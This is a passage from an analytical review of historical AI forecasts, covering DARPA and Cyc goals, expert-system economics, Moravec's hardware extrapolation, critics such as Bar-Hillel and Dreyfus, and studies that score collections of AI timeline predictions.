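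| DARPA: 1,000-word speech, adapted to the speaker | 1988 | Hit in 1987 | 0.8 |
| DARPA: 10,000-word speech from anyone | 1992 | About 1992 in quiet conditions; a miss if the noise requirement counts | About 1.0 in quiet |
| DARPA: vehicle crosses 50 km of country | About 1992 | Miss; 2005 on desert tracks | 2.4 |
| DARPA: machine vision copes with a changing scene | 1992 | Miss; 2007, when robot cars drove among other traffic in a DARPA contest | 2.7 |
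| DARPA: assistant for fighter pilots | Early 1990s | Miss; never in a standard cockpit | None; no agreed measure |
| DARPA: planning aid for naval commanders | None usable | In use by 1987 | None |

The 2005 and 2007 vehicles relied heavily on laser scanners, so anyone who insists on cameras would give vision a higher ratio.

### Cyc and the 2,000 person-years

Expert systems contained no knowledge outside their subject. A program for diagnosing blood infections could not take into account that dead people stay dead unless somebody had written a rule about it. Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, proposed to fix this with a system called Cyc, which would hold an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge in a form a computer could reason with. He estimated that writing down this knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, and he expected that Cyc could then learn the rest by reading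 books and newspapers.

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies formed to compete with Japan, sponsored Lenat. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, starting in 1983. Those figures seem to describe the whole consortium rather than Cyc. 400 people would have finished Lenat's 2,000 person-years of work in five years, and Trappl gives the budget of MCC's AI project as $15 million a year for ten years, a total of $150 million.

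Cyc never became able to continue learning on its own. When MCC began to fall apart in 1994, the project moved to a private company, which continued to expand it and sell licences. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules. Haigh suggests that one obstacle may have been that a single consistent knowledge base is impossible to build.

Cyc has no delay ratio because Lenat estimated effort rather than years. His more important prediction, about what would happen once that effort was complete, failed. Language models later learned a great deal from books and newspapers without anyone first writing an encyclopedia of rules for them.

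### XCON and the market for expertise

XCON was the best evidence that expert systems could make money. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) claimed to save $40 million or more each year with it and a sister system, and other companies reasonably wondered whether they could match that. The difficulty was upkeep, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM.

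DEC could easily afford them. At a generous guess of $150,000 a year each, they would have cost about $9 million a year in total. DEC sold complicated computers in a huge number of combinations, and every mistake in an order delayed an expensive machine. But few other companies had a decision that was so valuable, came up so often and depended on knowledge that people could write down as rules.

According to a leading AI textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and saved an estimated $10 million a year, or $100,000 per system. DEC had 40 systems in 1988, with about one and a half maintenance staff for each. At that staffing level and the same guess about pay, a DuPont system would have cost more than twice as much to maintain as it saved. DuPont's systems must have been much simpler to maintain, and it is hard to see how a company could have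 had both XCON's power and DuPont's costs.

Rules also become harder to manage as they accumulate, because a new rule can interfere with any of the old ones. XCON grew from 480 rules to more than 10,000, which raised the number of possible pairs from about 115,000 to about 50 million. Most pairs never interact, but somebody has to find the ones that do. Boden had warned in Trappl and Vasko's 1983 collection that the interactions would eventually become too difficult to control.

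Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional's decisions. That may be true of a narrow problem that doesn't change, but DEC's product range kept changing, and each new component could make old rules wrong.

#### What the sales figures can support

Market forecasts are much harder to score than forecasts of what machines would do. According to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, including robots, vision systems and specialised hardware. Roland and Shiman cite a US Department of Commerce estimate of only about $900 million worldwide in 1994. Sales of some products did fall, but much of the difference may come from different definitions of AI.

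This makes any projection of total sales hard to check. A hypothetical 1984 forecast of a $2 billion market in 1990 could be right if robots and vision systems count, but wrong if only expert-system software does. A delay ratio would have no clear meaning without the forecaster's definition and sales figures that use the same one.

The actions of investors and managers are a better guide to what they expected. Trappl reported that American AI software companies had raised more than $100 million in venture capital by the mid-1980s. Peter Hart, who started one such company, recalled that a new one seemed to form every week. Investors were right to expect expert systems to spread, and more than 1,000 probably already existed, but their expectation that companies would keep paying specialist suppliers for them mostly proved wrong.

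The makers of Lisp machines had made an even narrower bet, that AI programs would stay popular and would also run much better on special hardware than on ordinary computers. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations on that basis. Ordinary workstations improved so quickly that both companies would have been in trouble even if their customers had kept using AI. Lisp Machines went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

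Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of research laboratories in the 1970s and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Database companies such as Oracle became enormous because almost every business could use the same product for its own records. An expert-system company could sell a general program for applying rules, but the customer still had to find the expert, extract the rules and keep them up to date. Few people knew how to do this, and the boom had driven up their wages.

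#### Why the money fell

Failed forecasts explain more of the late-1980s downturn than of the cuts in the 1970s. Companies had bought expert systems to save on scarce human experts, then found that they had to hire a new kind of expert to maintain the systems. DARPA dropped a vehicle project that was far behind its goals and continued to support speech recognition, which was meeting its goals. In 1976, by contrast, it had ended a speech programme that had met its targets.

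But other factors may also have contributed to the downturn. Communications of the ACM cites budget cuts under President Reagan, and DARPA's leaders had become more interested in numerical supercomputing. The Lisp-machine makers would probably have failed anyway. Japan's government continued to fund its project through the planned ten years and beyond, although the project had missed some of its most ambitious goals.

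### Moravec and Waltz: forecasts from hardware

The few forecasts of human-level AI from this period had almost nothing to do with expert systems. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists knew roughly what it does to an image, and Moravec had worked on programs that did similar things. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match it. He then treated the whole brain as about 10,000 times as big a job:

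10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³ calculations a second

Moravec expected, based on the trend in computer prices, that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. This implies that the price of a given amount of computing would fall 10,000-fold in twenty years, or by half every 18 months.

Moravec was too cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple computers, for about $5 million, and ran them at just over 10¹³ calculations a second. The delay ratio is 15 ÷ 22 = 0.7. Games consoles costing $500 reached the same peak speed in 2020, for a ratio of 32 ÷ 42 = 0.8. These machines are only that fast when doing many simple calculations at once, but his estimate for the brain was so rough that this hardly matters.

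The Virginia Tech machine was no more intelligent than the computers it was made from. If 10¹³ calculations a second had been enough by itself, human-level AI would have followed soon after 2003. It had not arrived 23 years later, at least if such an AI must be able to do a plumber's work. However, Moravec allowed more time for the machines themselves, writing that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. That forecast runs to 2038, so it is still unresolved.

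Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power may be wrong. If the brain does the equivalent of 100 times as many calculations as he thought, prices have to halve between six and seven more times, which takes about ten years at his rate. A millionfold error would add thirty years. So even a large error delays the forecast date by a surprisingly short time, provided that prices continue to fall and the obstacle is a lack of computing power.

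The second condition is the doubtful one. Moravec's figure is for running a brain, and a newly built brain would know nothing. Thirty years of learning lasts about a billion seconds, which is 10²² calculations at 10¹³ a second. A supercomputer that only just matched the brain would need the whole thirty years to do them, even if somebody already knew how to make it learn. Present-day forecasters who extrapolate computing power usually also estimate how much computation training would take.

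Muehlhauser notes that David Waltz, an AI researcher at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, also made a forecast in 1988 by comparing trends in computer power with an estimate of the brain's. His argument has the same gap as Moravec's, because human-level AI would arrive with sufficient hardware only if researchers had suitable programs ready by then. But both men based their forecasts on a trend that continued for decades, at a time when most of the AI industry was writing rules by hand.

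## Sceptics and insiders who warned of disappointment

AI's early critics made three claims that are easy to confuse: that the methods of the day would stall, that a particular task was a long way off, and that no machine would ever do it. Several critics made all three. They were right that the methods would stall, but machines later did the tasks they had called impossible.

The critics' reasons matter more than how many of their forecasts came true. A forecast that AI will never do something can be refuted but not confirmed, and a forecast that it won't do something very hard within a short time is easy to get right.

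### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, was by his own account probably the only person in the world working on machine translation more than half-time in June 1952. He toured the American research centres in late 1958, and in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) he estimated that the field had grown to more than 200 full-time workers and spending of $3 million a year. Many researchers had come to believe that a working system was close, but Bar-Hillel thought that the many problems they had solved were only the easy ones.

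His main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. It uses the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the playpen because they know roughly how big pens and toy boxes are. The surrounding words don't contain that information, so a program can't find it by processing more of them.

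Bar-Hillel's colleagues replied that they could give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical" because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and because people infer most of what they know when they need it rather than storing it. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer such facts.

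Bar-Hillel also explained why partial success was misleading. Suppose a 20-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program settles 16 words and leaves four with three possible meanings each, so 3⁴ = 81 renderings remain. The program has eliminated over 99 per cent of the possibilities and looks nearly finished. But the last few words are the hard ones, and he expected them to take many times as much effort as the rest.

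His conclusions varied in strength. He wrote that fully automatic translation of human quality would not come "in the foreseeable future". He also wrote that it was unattainable "altogether", and that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" meant. In a passage that Nirenburg (1995) quotes, he limited a similar argument to "present day machines".

The modest version held up for more than half a century, but "altogether" proved wrong. Language models now routinely handle sentences like the one about the pen. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined annual contests in which annotators mark the errors in human and machine translations. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Between 19 and 87 per cent of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair, contained at least one error.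 But Bar-Hillel's standard was an average qualified translator, not a perfect one, so his "never" had failed by 2024, after 64 years.

Bar-Hillel also warned against programs that simply choose the most frequent translation of a word. He feared that their output would read smoothly even where it was wrong, so readers would have no reason to check it. His warning still applies to fluent machine output. But he also thought researchers overestimated the usefulness of statistics, and the systems that eventually succeeded learned statistical patterns from huge numbers of examples.

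### An argument that would also rule out brains

The librarian Mortimer Taube published a book-length attack on AI in 1961. Muehlhauser found its first four chapters so unpersuasive that he stopped there.

Taube's first major argument was that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel ruled out machine intelligence. Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable within that system. But brains produce intelligent behaviour without violating the theorem, and Taube apparently never explained why machines couldn't do the same.

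Taube's second argument was that the elements of two languages don't match one to one, so translation requires intuition, which computers can't have. He was right about languages, but he offered little except Gödel's theorem again to support the claim about computers. Bar-Hillel's case was much better because he gave a sentence that anyone could try on a program and explained what knowledge the program would lack. Taube also seemed to argue that machines couldn't learn, although he admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers.

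### Shannon and Pierce in 1961

At a 1961 panel discussion at MIT, the optimists failed to persuade John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later chaired the committee on machine translation. Pierce began by saying that he was no expert on computers, then described what the programs of the time couldn't do. John McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was "static", because it rested on current computers and practices, some of them already obsolete. Marvin Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too.

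Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" He lived until 2002, and by then banks had machines that read handwritten cheques. But Minsky's bet was about the 704 and had no date, so it can't be scored. Pierce's view can't be scored either, because he said he did not know what was going to happen.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, agreed that a computer could in principle imitate the brain, but only if somebody could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. Even then, the imitation might be very slow. Computers performed one small operation at a time and could fail because of a single wrong connection, whereas the brain did many things at once and kept working when many of its parts failed.

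Shannon therefore suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described job. This is a fair description of a modern neural network, where the ability to recognise a face is spread over a vast number of adjustable connections. But these networks run on digital chips, so the programs changed more than the type of machine.

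Two of his forecasts had dates, and both came true. In 1961 he was almost certain that within a decade components would shrink about as dramatically as they had when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Chips with thousands of transistors were on sale by 1971. In 1963 he expected nothing very spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells "within the next decade or two", unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He still called the research important and said it had a "long-range future".

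### Dreyfus against rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote the most detailed early critique. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation recruited him to evaluate the AI research led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon and then released his report over their objections. In 1972 he expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that researchers in game playing, problem solving and translation had each succeeded early on simple tasks, made large promises and then run into unexpected difficulty. Pattern recognition had proved hard from the start. He compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

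He collected failed forecasts as evidence. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, said that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. Even Bar-Hillel, who was sceptical about machine translation, repeated an estimate in 1959 that a reliable and versatile machine for reading print was about five years away. The inventor Ray Kurzweil introduced one in 1976, 17 years after the estimate, so the delay ratio is 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4.

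Dreyfus's main argument concerned how people avoid endless searching. He quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who notices that an opponent's rook is undefended and only then starts working through moves. Newell and Simon had themselves estimated that players consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus concluded that the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn, and that the whole board had somehow drawn the player's attention to it.

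A program had no such ability, so it needed rules of thumb to decide which moves to examine. Rules strict enough to keep the search manageable would sometimes discard the winning move.

The problem was worse outside games. A person betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. The programmer can't list all such facts in advance because there is no end to them. A program that tried to check them all would never finish, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race.

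Dreyfus expected computers to do well at rote association and simple formal problems such as checkers. He expected little progress on complex formal problems like chess and none on everyday activities such as understanding language or recognising distorted patterns.

Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but after reading the report he judged the critique largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, "for roughly the right reasons". He offered this as an impression and did not argue it in detail at the time. The later record of symbolic AI supports his judgment, especially the disappointment of Cyc, which tried to write down everyday knowledge, roughly the task Dreyfus had said nobody could complete.

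Muehlhauser is more generous about the word "never", noting that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with symbolic methods. That explains some passages, but Dreyfus was wrong about the machine itself when he wrote that the digital computer lacks tolerance for ambiguity "by definition" and that everyday intelligence would have to wait for "non-digital automata".

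He mentioned a program that generated and tested its own features for recognising patterns, but dismissed it as rigid enumeration. Later programs avoided his objection by learning their own features.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus wrote that Newell and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Both statements were about existing programs, but in the popular story he claimed that no computer could beat a ten-year-old at chess, and then a computer beat him. *MacHack Attack*, an article on a chess website, repeats that claim. His statement about amateur chess was doubtful even then, since the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* credits a student program at MIT with beating amateurs by 1962.

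In 1967 Dreyfus lost in 37 moves to Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, according to the game list in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. The program itself was a more serious problem for him than the loss, which did not refute anything he had written about programs in 1965. Greenblatt had added fifty rules of thumb from his own knowledge of chess, and ChessBase quotes him as putting the program's official rating at 1523, about the level of a local club player. Dreyfus had written that such methods were probably near their limit, but in chess they improved greatly within two years.

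Dreyfus also wrote that there would "always be games that people can win and machines cannot", though he conceded that in chess the obstacle was only practical. World champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to a program in 2006, and no player now has a realistic chance against the best programs. But Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion by November 1967, since a program of club strength was far below championship level.

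| Claim | Kind | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel 1960: no automatic translation of human quality in the foreseeable future | Task is far off | None; no usable date |
| Bar-Hillel 1960: no such translation at all | Never | Miss by 2024 |
| Taube 1961: computers cannot translate because they lack intuition | Never | Miss by 2024 |
| Shannon 1963: nothing very spectacular from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two | Task is far off | Hit |
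| Dreyfus 1965: existing methods are near their limit | Methods will stall | None; no usable date. Soon wrong for chess, largely right for language |
| Dreyfus 1965: digital computers cannot handle natural language or distorted patterns | Never | Miss by 2024 |
| Dreyfus 1965: people will always win some games against machines | Never | Miss for chess |

### The worst case of 1984

By 1984 some of the warnings came from leading AI researchers. That August Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual meeting in Austin. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. McDermott described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years, and sketched a worst case for five years later. He said that some people called this scenario the "AI Winter", a play on "nuclear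 winter", the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war.

Wikipedia's *AI winter* credits the warning at this meeting to Roger Schank, also of Yale, and Minsky. Schank was on the panel, but the transcript does not list Minsky as a speaker. The mistake may come from a *Fortune* article of the same year that reported both men's doubts.

Thomas Haigh wrote in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described". Taken item by item, it was much less complete:

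| McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" | Partly. DARPA dropped its vehicle in 1987, but the vehicle had driven on roads, and the speech research was going well |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere | Partly, but later. The project met the low end of its speed target in 1992 and found few customers |
| Japan's government immediately leaves computing | No. It funded the project for the full ten years and beyond |
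| Every start-up fails | No. Lisp Machines went bankrupt in 1987, but Symbolics lasted until 1993 |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Not all. In 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation still had 59 people maintaining its expert systems |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | No. DARPA's basic AI spending was falling by 1988, but total federal spending on AI had more than doubled since 1984 |
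| Everybody renames their research | Partly. Researchers on neural networks used names such as "machine learning", but mainly because "AI" had come to mean symbolic methods |

McDermott said he thought neither the worst case nor "even a milder version of it" was very likely. A milder version did happen, so people now remember him for describing an outcome he thought unlikely. He gave no probability, so his forecast has no Brier score.

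The other panellists mostly expected a milder downturn. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly forecast a shake-out among AI companies. He also said that government funding would probably grow, and it did for about four years. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed the expert system XCON, argued that disappointed customers would learn what the technology could do instead of abandoning it, but many did abandon it. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. This describes the federal budgets fairly well, but not the market for Lisp machines.

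Schank came closest to explaining how the trouble would start. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but trained researchers were scarce, so the companies were using people who had read a book on the subject. He expected those groups to disappoint their employers, who would then complain to senior defence officials. The first part of his prediction largely came true, since most companies failed to build the skills they needed to use expert systems, but DARPA dropped the vehicle for its own reasons.

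Schank also admitted to a failed forecast. Ten years earlier, a colleague had told him he was promising too much, and he had replied that he could do it in ten years. He now thought even fifty years might not be enough.

Two articles in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, gave business readers similar warnings. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment, "as happened before". In 1984 Minsky and Schank said that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques and had become practical only because computers were cheaper. They said that real advances would need breakthroughs in programming. Expert systems were selling well at the time, but Minsky and Schank were right that they were not a step towards general intelligence.

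### Could an outsider have told?

Muehlhauser imagined forecasting AI in the 1950s and 1960s. He thought that with under 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. But he was judging with hindsight, and he admitted that he might have ignored Dreyfus as a philosopher attacking prestigious computer scientists, or assumed that the attack contained some technical mistake he couldn't see.

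The dispute's tone would not have helped. Dreyfus compared the field to alchemy. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. One chapter, headed "Liars?", discussed whether Simon had hidden his difficulties.

Some of the evidence, though, could be checked in any decent library. A well-known scientist had praised Gelernter's program for finding a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was an elementary one about triangles and that the proof dated from about 300 AD.

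At a 1984 panel in Austin, an audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON. John McDermott's answer gave any investor listening good reason to be careful. He named several, but said he did not know how regularly companies used the ones from outside Digital Equipment or how much money they saved.

Judging how long the obstacles would last was much harder. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus argued best when they named something a program needed and showed that its programmers had no way to supply it, but they were wrong to conclude that nobody ever would. Their strongest arguments assumed that people would have to write down the relevant facts and rules, and became much weaker once programs could learn from examples. An outsider in 1965 could not have known when that would happen, but could have noticed the assumption, since Shannon had already suggested a different kind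 of machine in 1961.

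## Studies that scored many forecasts at once

Because famous forecasts are a poor sample, a few researchers have tried to collect every AI timeline they could find. Most of the dates in their collections have not yet passed, so the researchers mainly compared the forecasts with each other.

For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had found by searching the literature back to 1950. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute, paid for the search. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

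Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer in a survey. Some wording required judgement. For example, "within thirty years", written in 2000, becomes 2015 if it describes a range and 2030 if it describes a date. Armstrong published his estimates in *AI timeline prediction data* and encouraged readers to make their own. He also noted that the 95 included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

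Two experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so many of the experts had to be wrong whatever happened. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). This fits the old complaint that AI is always about twenty years away, soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass the researcher in mid-career.

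But two-thirds of the experts gave some other answer. Forecasters also like round numbers such as 20 and 25, and the coding may have added a few more, since "within forty years" is recorded as twenty if it describes a range.

Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these (22 per cent) put AI within five years either side of the expected death. About nine would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of an edited version of the collection, reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and predicted wait. If the law held, the correlation would be strongly negative, because older people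 would expect much shorter waits.

By 2012, 15 of the forecasts had failed. They had predicted waits similar to those in the other forecasts, and Armstrong and Sotala suggested that recent forecasters might be making the same mistakes. The similarity is weak evidence of that. A forecast made in 1990 could fail by 2012 only if it predicted a wait of less than about 22 years, so the recent failures were bound to be short forecasts. Two people can also predict the same wait for different reasons.

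Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument from psychology. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback, because nobody has seen it arrive. Forecasting is even harder if AI needs new ideas as well as hard work. Managers can estimate how long a large engineering job will take, but Armstrong and Sotala doubted that anyone could say when mathematicians would settle the Riemann hypothesis. It had then been open for 153 years. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it 14 years later, in November 2026.

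### The misread column

The study's most striking claim was that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this claim to a spreadsheet mistake. The public data had no column showing who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, such as from a model or a philosophical argument, and one of these was "expert authority". It applied to 62 forecasts and not to the other 33, which exactly matches the sizes of the paper's expert and non-expert groups. Sotala agreed that somebody must have misread the column as showing who was an expert.

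"Expert authority" apparently meant that an expert had offered a date without reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on experts. The label therefore excluded AI researchers who argued from hardware trends but included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose article contained the forecast that Minsky denied. Five people, including I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but another 30 were doubtful for other reasons, and she concluded that the comparison revealed little about experts.

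Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the kind of person who made them. In the table, AGI researchers are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI. The last column adds AI Impacts' median dates for forecasts made since 2000.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 per cent | 8 per cent | 2033 |
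| Other AI researchers | 27 per cent | 23 per cent | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47 per cent | 20 per cent | 2030 |
| Others | 13 per cent | 50 per cent | 2101 |
| All | 36 per cent | 22 per cent | 2042 |

The groups no longer look alike, but they are tiny. The percentages fit groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, so a single forecast in the "others" group changes its percentage by 12 or 13 points. Even the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the first column could be due to chance. Randomly shuffling those 35 forecasts between the two groups would put the AGI group at least that far ahead about one time in nine.

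Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to answer 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. That seems right for AGI researchers and futurists, but it overstates the pattern among the other AI researchers, since almost as many of them chose a date more than 75 years away.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) regretted the mistake but was proud that publishing the data had allowed somebody to find it. He still maintained that AI experts forecast timelines poorly, because they disagree widely, many of their past forecasts failed, and the psychology of expertise gives little reason to expect skill.

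The first two points are sound, but they apply to individual forecasters. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) argues that a group's combined forecast may still be quite informative when most of its members are wrong by decades. If half of a group predicts 2020, half predicts 2060, and the event happens in 2040, every member is off by 20 years but the average is exactly right. The psychological argument is a reason to expect bad forecasts, but it doesn't show how bad they are.

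### Who gets into a collection

Before analysing the collection, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results, forecasts that were not about general AI, and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. It also added some forecasts that the original search had missed. The edited version has 65 forecasts.

Some of the original entries were obviously biased. Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitch Kapor bet against it. As AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out, the collection included only Kurzweil's side as a forecast.

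AI Impacts also describes a form of this bias that careful recording cannot remove. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others have no reason to, because their books stop too early. The ten authors' median date is about 2050, but a researcher who collects dates from the books will find a median of about 2025.

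People are also more likely to publish a forecast that AI will arrive soon, because it will surprise readers and because someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred.

Surveys should suffer less from this, because they include people who might never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. The survey medians ranged from two years earlier than the statements to 23 years later, and three roughly matched them. AI Impacts roughly estimates that public statements are early by less than a decade. Michie's 1972 poll, whose respondents expected long waits, fits the same pattern.

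A survey of AI researchers can still be too optimistic if optimists are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on this effect. Since 2000, AGI researchers' median date has been 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. Some of that gap may reflect knowledge rather than optimism, since people who work on general AI might have noticed something that their colleagues missed. Whatever the cause, most of the forecasts come from researchers, who made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000 that AI Impacts could sort into groups.

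The collection is weakest on the period before the downturns, with only six forecasts from before 1980. All six expected a shorter wait than the collection's overall median of 30 years, and AI Impacts puts the probability of that happening by chance at 1.6 per cent. This figure is the probability of six heads in a row, (1/2)⁶, so it assumes that the forecasts were independent, which they probably weren't.

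The later forecasts also come from a few social circles. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 and found that three groups supplied 46 of them:

- the earliest AI scientists, with five forecasts;
- futurists who got to know each other in the 1990s, largely through two mailing lists, with 18;
- people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, with 23.

The search may explain some of this. Kruel published most of his interviews on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the futurist circle. Wang and Potter were working for MIRI, so these forecasts were easy for them to find. Muehlhauser thought searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts, and in his own reading he came across several that the collection lacked.

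Kruel's interviewees were at least a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But their forecasts were not all about the same event. The AI researcher Pei Wang took the question to be about a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, even if it behaves differently. Nils Nilsson answered a question about when machines could do around 80 per cent of human jobs.

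These problems also weaken one of the collection's more worrying patterns. Forecasters before and after 2000 expected similar waits, so the predicted date seems to recede as time passes. If they had been converging on 2040, those writing in 2010 would have expected a wait twenty years shorter than those writing in 1990. The similar waits might mean that forecasters pay little attention to evidence, but they are not very surprising, because most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of each other and many of the forecasters knew each other.

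Muehlhauser's reading of the early period has become fairly standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) agrees that people commonly exaggerate the early hype, which came from a few prominent voices. It adds that the most visible forecasts still systematically underestimated how hard perception and common sense would be. Published forecasts are also an unrepresentative sample today. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly exercise that scores public forecasts, most forecasts about 2025 had overestimated progress, but people who expect little progress seldom publish forecasts.

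### How forecasts of other technologies turned out

AI forecasts might have failed about as often as other long-range technology forecasts. The best-known test of such forecasts used *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel to judge the list.

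Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good forecast that had come true, and a 3 meant one that had not happened yet. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Under this strict rule, a forecast that six judges rated 2 and two rated 3 would fail with an average of 2.25, even though most of the panel thought it had come true.

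About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The best included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for each forecast, but Muehlhauser found a way to set a minimum. They had a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". At most, that means odds of five to one in favour, or 83 per cent. They must therefore have given the 100 "very likely" innovations more than 83 per cent each. With exactly 83 per cent for every forecast, their Brier score, where lower is better, would be

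0.45 × (0.83 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.83 − 0)² ≈ 0.39

Giving every forecast a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25. Any higher probability makes their score worse, and Muehlhauser thinks they really expected 90 to 95 per cent of the list to come true.

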